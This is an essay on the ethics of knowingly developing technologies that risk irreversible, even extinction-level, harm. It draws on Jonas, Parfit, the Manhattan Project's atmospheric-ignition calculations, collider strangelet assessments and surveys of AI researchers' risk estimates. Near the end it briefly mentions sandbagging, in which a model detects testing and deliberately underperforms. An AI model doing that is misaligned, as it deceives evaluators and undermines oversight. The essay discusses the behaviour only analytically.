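# The ethics of knowingly working on a technology that might do irreversible harm

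## The question and the terms it needs

In applied ethics, most work on dangerous technology concerns which technologies governments and companies should fund, allow or forbid. A narrower part concerns the people who develop them. Some physicists, virologists, climate engineers and AI researchers have helped to develop technologies that they thought could go disastrously wrong, and philosophers still disagree about how to judge these people.

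The question is sharpest when a person believes that the technology she helps to build has a significant chance of doing irreversible harm to people who have not agreed to that risk. Nobody has deceived or forced her, and she could resign tomorrow, but she keeps working on it. Does she act wrongly, and if so, how much blame does she deserve?

This topic contains three questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one: whether anyone should build the technology, whether a particular person may contribute to it, and whether she deserves blame for contributing. An answer to one does not settle the others. If nobody should build the technology but others will do so regardless, it might still be permissible for her to help make their version less likely to fail. Conversely, even if a project is worthwhile, someone who knows she lacks the skill for its safety-critical part should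 not work on that part. And an engineer whose employer has hidden bad test results from her may do something she ought not to do without deserving blame for it.

### Why the question is a modern one

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that technical power has outgrown an ethics made for dealings between neighbours. He had already set out the core of this argument in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973). On his account, older ethics dealt with acts whose good or harm was close in time and place. People had obligations to their contemporaries, and a decent person needed no science to know what those obligations were. Nature seemed too large to damage. Because people could do little at a distance, they had little duty to foresee distant effects, and nobody held them responsible for such effects if they had acted with good will and due care. Jonas argued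 that modern technology breaks these assumptions because its effects reach across the planet and into the far future, accumulate, and are sometimes irreversible. Knowing what one is doing therefore becomes a duty in its own right, and because people can make things whose effects they can't fully predict, admitting ignorance becomes part of that duty.

Jonas thought that even Kant's ethics failed here. Kant's test is whether one can will the principle of one's act as a universal law without contradicting oneself, and the thought that humanity should one day end contains no contradiction. So Jonas proposed another rule: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He believed that only metaphysics could support it. As Young describes it in *Hans Jonas*, his metaphysics holds that nature itself strives towards conscious life. A reader can reject this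 metaphysics and still accept Jonas's diagnosis of where earlier ethics fails.

The diagnosis is less helpful to someone deciding about a job. Jonas's main examples were damage to the biosphere and the remaking of human beings through medicine and genetics, changes that many people bring about together over a long time. He also meant his rule for public policy and said it applies on a larger scale than private conduct. The rule therefore addresses whether anyone should build the technology, but leaves open most of the difficulty, which is working out what one member of a society should do under a rule meant for the whole society.

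### Risk, uncertainty and harm that nobody can undo

Decision theorists speak of a decision under *risk* when the person deciding knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette wheel. Under *uncertainty*, she knows the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. Under *ignorance*, she does not even know all the possible outcomes. The economist Frank Knight distinguished the first two in 1921, reserving the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty, as Placani and Broadhead recount in *Risk and Responsibility in Context* (2024). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) reports a weaker sense of "ignorance", in which a person knows the outcomes but has no information about how likely they are. The stronger sense fits new technologies better because, as Van de Poel and Sand point out in *Responsibility beyond Control* (2023), people may be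 unable to discover some of the risks of a new technology before the harm occurs.

Strictly speaking, hardly any real decision is made under risk, with known probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the clear cases are textbook ones with fair dice and coins, and anyone who treats another decision that way has chosen to simplify it. The simplification does little damage when engineers have counted a machine part's failures for years, but it is much more doubtful when the probability is an expert's estimate for a type of part that nobody has yet used. Outside this technical sense, "risk" keeps its everyday meaning, the possibility of something unwelcome.

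*Irreversible harm* is harm that nobody can undo or compensate for in a way the victims could accept. A single death meets this definition, so irreversibility alone does not distinguish the technologies in question from cars or ladders. Scale also matters, and so does what remains afterwards. Most disasters leave survivors who can mourn, sue, rebuild and change the rules. Extinction, the extreme case, leaves nobody to do any of this and prevents every later life. A less extreme example is editing human genes in a way that later generations inherit. Placani and Broadhead describe a chapter in their volume in which Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues that nobody could compensate for some of the possible losses, even in principle. She concludes that responsible people avoid such risks unless they have extraordinary reasons for taking them.

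*Risk imposition* is exposing another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who throws a brick down on a person from a high building with someone who throws the brick without looking to see whether anyone is below. The second thrower does not aim at anyone, but he still needs a justification for exposing the people in the street to risk, even if the brick lands on empty pavement. It also matters whether those people chose the risk, accepted it from somebody else, or never accepted it. A test pilot and the villagers under her flight path may face the same probability of death, but only the pilot has agreed to it. Moral theories differ widely on when it is permissible to impose a risk that people have not accepted.

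### Three senses of "ought"

Much disagreement about risky work comes from an ambiguity in the word "ought". In *On What Matters*, the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three senses of "ought" and three matching senses of "wrong". *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing that the beliefs the available evidence gives her decisive reason to hold were true.

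A doctor's choice of drug shows how much the senses can differ. The example originated with Donald Regan and Frank Jackson, and *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) discusses Michael Zimmerman's version. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One of drugs A and C would cure him and the other would kill him, and on her evidence each is equally likely to be the cure. The table gives Zimmerman's values for the outcomes.

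| Option | What Jill's evidence supports | Expectable value | What would in fact happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | Complete cure (50) |
| Drug B | Certain partial cure (40) | 40 | Partial cure (40) |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | Death (−100) |
| No drug | Certain permanent illness (0) | 0 | Permanent illness (0) |

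The expectable value is the sum of the possible values, each weighted by its probability, which for drug A is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. Jill ought to give drug A relative to the facts, but drug B relative to the evidence. If she has also misread the notes and is sure that drug C is a safe and complete cure, then she ought to give drug C relative to her beliefs, even though it will kill the patient.

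Jill knows that drug B is not the best option, because one of A and C would cure John completely, but any sensible doctor would still prescribe B. Zimmerman concluded that a conscientious person uses "ought" in the sense tied to expectable value, not in the fact-relative sense. Smith replied with a second doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry has no probabilities, but he knows that the worst result of doing nothing is −30, while two possible treatments could leave the patient without the use of a hand and have worst results of −110 and −160. A reliable senior colleague tells him, without giving figures, that doing nothing does not have the highest expectable value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing anyway. If so, Zimmerman's argument also counts against his own view, and the same kind of argument could be made against any rule that replaced it.

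The verdict on Harry is less obvious than the verdict on Jill. In the figures Smith gives for Harry's colleague, one of the treatments has only a 1% chance that the patient will lose the use of a hand, and its expectable value is 7, compared with −24 for doing nothing. Harry's caution is bad for his patient, and it results from his lacking evidence that his colleague has. But Smith is objecting to the claim that only one "ought" is worth having, and this objection does not undermine the advice to Jill.

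The Philosophers' Magazine article considers a simpler scheme in which "wrong" has one sense and takes a qualifier, such as "given only the facts" or "given only what the person believed." It argues that the qualifier fails because no limited set of facts settles what anyone ought to do. Whether a promise binds, for instance, depends on whether somebody extorted it. The article concludes that none of the options is satisfactory. Parfit's three senses are still adequate for practical purposes. A person deciding what to do cannot consult facts she lacks, so she has to go by as much evidence as she can get. The fact-relative sense is for judging in hindsight and for advisers who know more than she does.

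### Wrongness, blame and responsibility

An act is *wrong* if the person should not have done it, and she is *blameworthy* if she deserves blame for it. Placani and Broadhead list the usual conditions for blame: the person is capable of moral agency, she helped to cause the outcome, she acted freely, she knew or should have known what she was doing, and she did something wrong. Whether the last condition is met can depend on which of Parfit's senses of "wrong" is meant. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011), a summary of the relevant chapter, describes his six cases of doctors, including one who prescribes what he believes is poison and accidentally saves his patient. Relative to the facts, this doctor did nothing wrong, yet he plainly deserves blame, so Parfit ties blame mainly to the belief-relative sense. He also holds that luck makes no difference to blame, so a would-be poisoner who fails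 is as much to blame as one who succeeds.

But blame does not depend only on what a person believes. Another of Parfit's doctors sincerely expects a drug to save the patient when all the evidence shows that it will kill. He does nothing wrong by his own beliefs, but most people would still blame him for negligence because he did not check. The people at issue here are more likely to be accused of recklessness, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. They have noticed the danger, so whether they are reckless depends on whether the risk is justified. A person who believes that her work may do terrible harm need not believe that she is acting wrongly, because she may think the risk is worth taking.

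"Responsibility" can also mean either a duty about the future or answerability for the past. Van de Poel and Sand define *forward-looking responsibility* as an obligation to see to it that something is the case. Following the philosopher Robert Goodin, they take this to involve satisfying oneself that some process will bring about the result, checking on that process from time to time, and stepping in when it falters. *Backward-looking responsibility* concerns an outcome that has already happened. It includes accountability (an obligation to explain one's part), liability (an obligation to put things right), and blameworthiness.

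Extinction upsets this scheme because it would leave nobody for a builder to explain herself to or compensate. She could still be blameworthy, because van de Poel and Sand define blameworthiness as being a proper target of blame, whether or not anyone does the blaming. They also note that people can ask the backward-looking question in advance, by imagining themselves after the event. People could ask it about extinction only in advance, since nobody would be left afterwards.

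### The engineer's case

An invented case puts numbers to these ideas. An engineer is one of 1,000 staff at a project developing a powerful new technology. Two rival projects are trying to build the same thing, and hers is the most careful of the three. She believes that building the technology now carries a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth within ten years, and that three more years of safety research would cut the chance to 5%. If the technology works, it will save many lives.

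The benefit belongs in the case because people can also die because of delay. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The family kept the instrument secret to protect its business, and other doctors had nothing like it until a Flemish surgeon showed his own version in 1723. In the meantime, mothers and infants died whom forceps could have saved. The parallel is limited, since the Chamberlens withheld a tool that endangered nobody and did so for money. But during three years of safety research, people would also die whom a working technology could have saved.

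The case leaves open how many lives the technology would save, what the two rivals would do if the careful project waited, and whether a replacement could do the engineer's job equally well. The 10% and the 5% are her beliefs, not observed frequencies, and a colleague with the same evidence might put them much higher or lower.

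## Estimating the risk and testing the estimate

The engineer cannot check her 10% by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because no technology has yet killed everyone. Builders who understood the physics have worked out what the disaster would require and whether their machine could supply it. Those without such a theory have relied on the opinions of well-informed people.

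### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb, which gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide at a high enough temperature can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, by science writer Philip Ball in Nautilus, dates it to July 1943, which does not fit the memories of Hans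 Bethe, another member of the group.

Bethe worked on the problem while Oppenheimer was away. In a 1991 interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. According to Bethe, Compton never saw this calculation and kept worrying.

A fuller calculation survives from 1946, the year after the first test. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would release energy with the rate at which the hot air would lose it. The reaction can spread only if the release is faster than the loss. At such temperatures, electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and that energy escapes because air is transparent to X-rays.

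Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In their worst case, every collision between two nuclei led to fusion, and every fusion passed on 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought realistic. Even then, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which they called the safety factor, never fell below about 1.6. It shrank as the air grew hotter and reached that minimum only at more than 100 billion degrees. To start the reaction, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air over 50 metres in radius to roughly that temperature, and no bomb then planned could do so.

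They were less confident in their closing lines, where they left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way and called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes this ending to show that the people in charge of the first test did not know it was safe. The report is dated a year after the test, so they could not have read it beforehand, but he is right about what they knew. Wiescher and Langanke point out that in July 1945 physicists had no data on the relevant fusion reactions. A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured them only in the 1950s, and found fusion less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

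None of this work produced a probability. The figure people now quote comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus, she wrote that Compton wanted the project to proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan says she reported that Compton had calculated the odds and found them slightly less than one in three million. The first figure is the most risk Compton would accept, while the second, about nine times smaller, is his estimate of the actual risk. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities", and Ball notes that many of Compton's supposed remarks to her repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

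In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) described public concern about chain reactions in air and water as "very well taken" and said that physicists needed to examine it in detail. By 1991 he was calling the idea of such reactions "absolute nonsense". The two remarks are compatible because the concern was reasonable until somebody had examined it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with doing that work but criticises the conditions. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the people judging whether the bomb was safe to test wanted it for their country. He suggests two checks that would have been possible despite the secrecy. A "red team" could have made the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists could have studied the problem afresh.

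### The collider and the strangelet

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999 newspapers took up a fear that it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were more stable than ordinary matter and had a negative charge, a single one could pull in nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

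Brookhaven asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to assess the danger. They argued from theory that strangelets are probably not stable, that stable ones would probably have a positive charge and so repel nuclei, and that a cold, dense lump is unlikely to form in such a hot collision. They also argued from observation. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei at similar energies and have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

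The comparison with the Moon is imperfect because a strangelet from a cosmic-ray collision would hit the Moon at great speed and might break up, whereas a collider's beams meet head-on and could leave one almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz (1999) tried to address this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of those collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would drift into stars and destroy them, but astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. From this, they concluded that the collider's chance of causing a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million.

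The physicist Adrian Kent argued that such a bound was not reassuring. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment that might kill 120 bystanders on average. Kent also calculated that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation, the risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in a thousand trillion per year, even if future generations were ignored.

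An upper bound is the most the risk could be, not an estimate of it, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent acknowledged that the Brookhaven panel rested its case mainly on theory, not on the bounds. But if the bounds alone are not good enough, the case for safety depends almost entirely on the theoretical argument, and it matters a great deal how likely that argument is to be wrong.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

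Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg addressed this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts put the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, they normally mean that this is the risk if their argument is sound. Anyone who has to act on the figure needs a different number, one that allows for the chance that the argument is unsound:

P(disaster) = P(disaster given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

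Suppose the stated risk of disaster is one in a billion, the argument for that figure has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, making the total risk about a thousand times the stated figure. With eight billion people at risk, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000. A better calculation that cut the stated risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the total would require a more reliable argument or an independent reason to think the disaster unlikely.

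Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used data on retractions to suggest that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 scientific papers have flaws that should lead to retraction, so a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Errors can be in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. Ord's history of the bomb describes an error made by some of the best physicists of the time. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. The lithium-7 contributed even more, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

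Ord uses the Bravo team's mistake about lithium-7 to cast doubt on the ignition calculation, which physicists had made with less time and less knowledge. The comparison is only partly fair. The Bravo team was trying to predict the yield correctly, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated every doubtful quantity, which protected them against errors in those quantities. But it didn't protect them against leaving out a reaction, as the Bravo team did when it treated lithium-7 as inert. Wiescher and Langanke identify one reaction that the 1946 report did not consider, in which neutrons from the bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. Omitting this reaction made no difference to the danger of ignition, but the method did not guarantee that an omitted reaction would be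 irrelevant to that danger.

One weakness of the formula is that somebody must guess the risk if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, and someone who thought strangelets absurd before reading any safety report would put that risk far below one in 1,000. The estimate of how likely the argument is to be flawed could also be wrong, and so could any estimate of that error. The formula therefore cannot give an exact answer, but it can show when a stated probability is lower than the argument's reliability can justify. Additional arguments help more than extra decimal places if they are independent, but two teams that learned physics from the same textbooks may well make the same mistake.

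### What AI researchers believe

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI rest on opinions, not on a calculation like the one for nitrogen. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 international experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause harm at various levels of severity within five years. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

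If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. They rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, as the most severe risk, with an average probability of 21.5%. With practical safeguards in place, five risks were still above 10%. These figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because a regional disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, could count as catastrophic on this scale.

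In earlier surveys, researchers estimated the risk of extinction directly. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers from a wider range of venues and got the same medians.

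These two medians are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the change of wording was enough to double the typical answer. Fewer than one in five of the people invited took part, and those who worried most may have been more likely to reply. Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while generalists with strong records on shorter-term questions gave 0.38%.

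In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, two of his former colleagues publicly gave their own views, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Such people know about models that the public has not seen, which adds some weight to their views on what AI will soon be able to do, but much less to their views on whether humanity would survive.

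### Whether the numbers measure anything

Several critics think such figures measure the speaker's opinion and not the hazard. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard breakdown of risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. For a flood, these are the chance that the river rises, the value of what stands on the flood plain, and how badly water would damage it. In the AI case, everyone is exposed, but it is unclear what the hazard is. If somebody uses AI to design a virus, the hazard is the virus, and estimating how likely it is to kill everyone is a job for epidemiologists. If the scenario is that AI systems come to dominate humanity, the likelihood depends on supply chains, sabotage and how resilient societies are, and people who test language models are not experts on those either.

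In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a machine too capable for humans to control, or whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not be enough. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects less to estimates of the risk than to the assumption that the makers of a technology are the best judges of it, which he thinks the industry has encouraged. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found calculated probabilities and thresholds throughout. They argue that such numbers make speculation seem precise and impartial, and give the people who produce them the authority of experts.

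Benthall's objection is the most useful of these because it identifies what is missing. Konopinski and his colleagues named a reaction, compared its energy gains with its losses, and identified the quantity that needed measuring. The figure of "more than 10%" is not based on any such analysis. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) reports that the physicist Max Tegmark has called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control over superintelligent AI. But Compton's colleagues had a theory of nuclear reactions to calculate with. Until AI companies have something comparable, a figure agreed on by several of them would amount to another opinion survey with fewer respondents.

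The other objections are weaker than they may seem. Newport's claim that dangerous capabilities are a long way off is also an estimate, and he offers no more of a calculation for it than Hubinger does for his. The field is also moving fast. In the same week, according to Nolan, OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said that it had begun training a significantly more powerful one. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so their review misses the two years of research that followed. Their point about false authority would also apply to a low number as much as to a high one. Saeri and colleagues concede that point about their own results, which they say "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

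Even if no published risk estimate is reliable, an engineer still has to decide whether to keep working on the technology. Either choice implies a judgement about whether the risk is low enough, and that judgement is harder to inspect without a number. Häggström agrees that no reliable probabilities exist for the release of new AI models, and he concludes that developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. This requirement cannot apply to every imagined disaster, because anyone could then halt any project by suggesting one. A reasonable condition is that somebody can describe a mechanism that survives initial scrutiny, as Teller did in 1942. Häggström tries to meet this condition by arguing that developers may build systems more capable than people before they know how to give them the right goals. His critics would say that this is still too vague to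 test.

### How much evidence is enough

Häggström's proposal raises the question of what would count as showing that a risk is small. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence alone cannot answer it. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the problem in that form at all.

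Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Let p be the probability that a technology is dangerous, L the loss from wrongly calling it safe, and D the loss from wrongly calling it dangerous, such as delayed benefits. Calling it safe has the lower expected loss only if p × L is smaller than (1 − p) × D, so p must be below D/(D + L). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is one half. If wrongly calling the technology safe is 999 times worse, it is one in 1,000. The same evidence can therefore be enough to call a belt buckle safe but not a reactor.

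Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists make choices that could be wrong long before they have a probability to report. In her main example, research on whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists disagreed about which growths on the same slides of rat liver were malignant. Counting the doubtful cases as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that a real danger is missed. Either choice affects the final number that regulators see.

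Douglas did not think this allows scientists to believe what suits them. In her later work she distinguished two roles for values. They may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they must not replace evidence. An engineer may demand stronger proof of safety because so much is at stake, but she must not conclude that the technology is safe because so many people need it.

Scientists who have not discussed these choices can misunderstand each other. Ord gives an example from 1939, when Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Both men thought they were being conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a dramatic but unproven possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions. Ord heard the same confusion among AI researchers. Those who build systems call it conservative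 to assume slow progress, while those who work on safety use the word for assuming fast progress.

### Where estimates go wrong

The people who know most about a dangerous technology are usually the people building it, so almost every estimate of its risk comes from someone with an interest in the answer. Busza, one of the four physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider, led an experiment there. Such an interest need not be financial, and it can push the estimate up or down. The bomb's designers had reason to want a low figure, while Bareis and colleagues suggest that AI companies benefit from the attention they get when people talk about uncontrollable AI. The engineer therefore cannot correct for bias by always raising or always lowering the figure. The engineer can more usefully find out whether anyone without a stake in the project has been able to check the reasoning, and what happened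 to any objections they raised.

A risk estimate can sound more precise than it is. "Three in a million" sounds like the result of a calculation, but it may never have been one, and writers still misquote it as "one in three million" without noticing. "More than 10%" is at least openly rough. Someone who would have said 3% last month and might say 30% next month should report that range and check whether her decision would be the same at both ends. If it would change, this is the uncertainty she most needs to reduce.

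The most dangerous mistake is to assume that a technology is safe because no one has found evidence of danger. The lack of such evidence is strong evidence of safety only if a search would probably have found the danger. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her system is dangerous, and it then passes a test that every safe system passes. If the test catches 95% of dangerous systems, her estimate should fall to about 0.6%. If it catches only half of them, her estimate should fall only to about 5%.

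It is doubtful whether tests can reliably estimate the risk from AI systems. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but that the risks needed further research. Häggström compares this call for research to the last line of the 1946 report on the atmosphere. He points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that users kept discovering new abilities in such models for months after their release. Unlike the nitrogen in the atmosphere, a model may also be able to detect that it is being tested and perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging.

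Past survival can mislead in a similar way. The Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody could have observed the opposite. In 2005, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom got around this problem by looking at when planets form. If natural events often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, yet the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such events strike a planet less than once in a billion years on average. Their method works for colliders because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, but it can't be used to estimate the risk of a technology that has no natural counterpart.

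## Deciding whether the risk may be imposed on others

Suppose the engineer has checked her reasoning and still puts the chance that her project will kill everyone at 10%. Nearly all the people who would die have never heard of the project. It seems obvious that she needs a justification for exposing them to that risk, but philosophers have found it hard to explain why without also condemning many ordinary activities.

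In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm could be and still violate someone's rights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive through a town without the consent of everyone who lives there, because each journey slightly raises the chance that a resident will die. Heating a house with gas would be wrong for the same reason. Philosophers call this result the *problem of paralysis*. Judith Jarvis Thomson later examined the claim behind it, that people have a right against every risk that others impose on them. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, calls this claim the "risk thesis".

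Denying that people have any rights against risk is no better. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger acts wrongly even if the gun does not fire, and would still act wrongly if it had a million chambers. An adequate theory has to imply that using the million-chamber gun is wrong and careful driving is permissible, even though the driver may be more likely to kill somebody.

### Whether a risk can wrong people it never harms

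Some philosophers think that a risk harms people even when the feared outcome never happens. They would disagree with an engineer who felt that nobody could complain if the technology worked and everyone survived. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, called the harm of being exposed to a risk a "risk-harm" and the harm of the feared outcome an "outcome-harm". Suppose an airline knowingly flies a plane with a defect that could make an engine fail, and the plane lands safely. On Finkelstein's view, the passengers were worse off during the flight because people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks.

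Stephen Perry had argued the opposite. In an example Steigleder adapts from him, a quarter of the adults who breathe in a certain dose of a toxin fall seriously ill. If illness depends on a hidden feature of a person's body, then each person's outcome is already settled, and the 25% describes only what observers don't know. The people without the feature have lost nothing. Perry later accepted that this analysis does not fit every case, since a toxin may also change everyone's body in a way that raises the chance of later illness. But the analysis fits the fear of igniting the atmosphere quite well, because the nitrogen in the air was never going to burn, and so the physicists' doubts in 1945 did not make anyone's life worse.

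Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, defends a similar conclusion with two cases. In one, Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who has not noticed her. She thinks she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. The one-in-six chance of killing him exists only in her mind, so it cannot set back Adam's interests. In the other case, the chance is real. A machine spins twenty lottery balls and will shoot Adam if it draws number 13. Rowe imagines a perfect predictor who knows that number 13 will not come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who learned this would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, which suggests that the risk alone was doing Adam no harm.

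Philosophers who think that risks themselves harm people have to say which interest suffers. John Oberdiek says it is autonomy, because a risk removes safe options, as hidden traps around a walker remove safe paths, whether or not the walker knows about them. Steigleder objects that holes dug for repairs also close off paths, and nobody minds them if they are visible and fenced. People object to traps because they are dangerous. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, adds the case of someone who shoots at a person in a coma, who has no freedom of movement to lose. She thinks the shooter harms the victim by denying his equal moral standing, which sets back his interest in dignity. Rowe replies that a shooter treats the target with the same contempt when the gun holds a blank, so the harm, if there is one, comes from the act and not from the risk.

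In any case, Placani's argument would not show that the engineer is acting wrongly. She makes it only about people who impose a risk because they want the harm to happen, and she leaves open which reckless or negligent risks also offend against dignity.

The engineer does not need to settle whether risks are harms, because an act can wrong someone without harming him. In Steigleder's example, Smith finds a pistol on a table, does not know whether it is loaded, points it at Jones on a whim and pulls the trigger. The pistol turns out to be empty. Jones was never in danger, yet Smith should not have done it, because a reasonable person in his position would have had to assume that the gun might fire. Steigleder concludes that a right not to be killed implies a right that others not take chances with one's life without sufficient reason. If that is correct, a good outcome would not by itself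 show that the engineer acted permissibly. The debate about harm matters more for compensation, which courts usually award only to people who have suffered a loss. Whether the engineer may impose the risk depends on which reasons are sufficient.

### Adding up expected harm

One answer is to compare expected benefits with expected harms, which avoids forbidding every action that carries some risk. This test permits driving, which brings large benefits and kills comparatively few people, but forbids playing Russian roulette on strangers, which brings nobody any benefit worth having.

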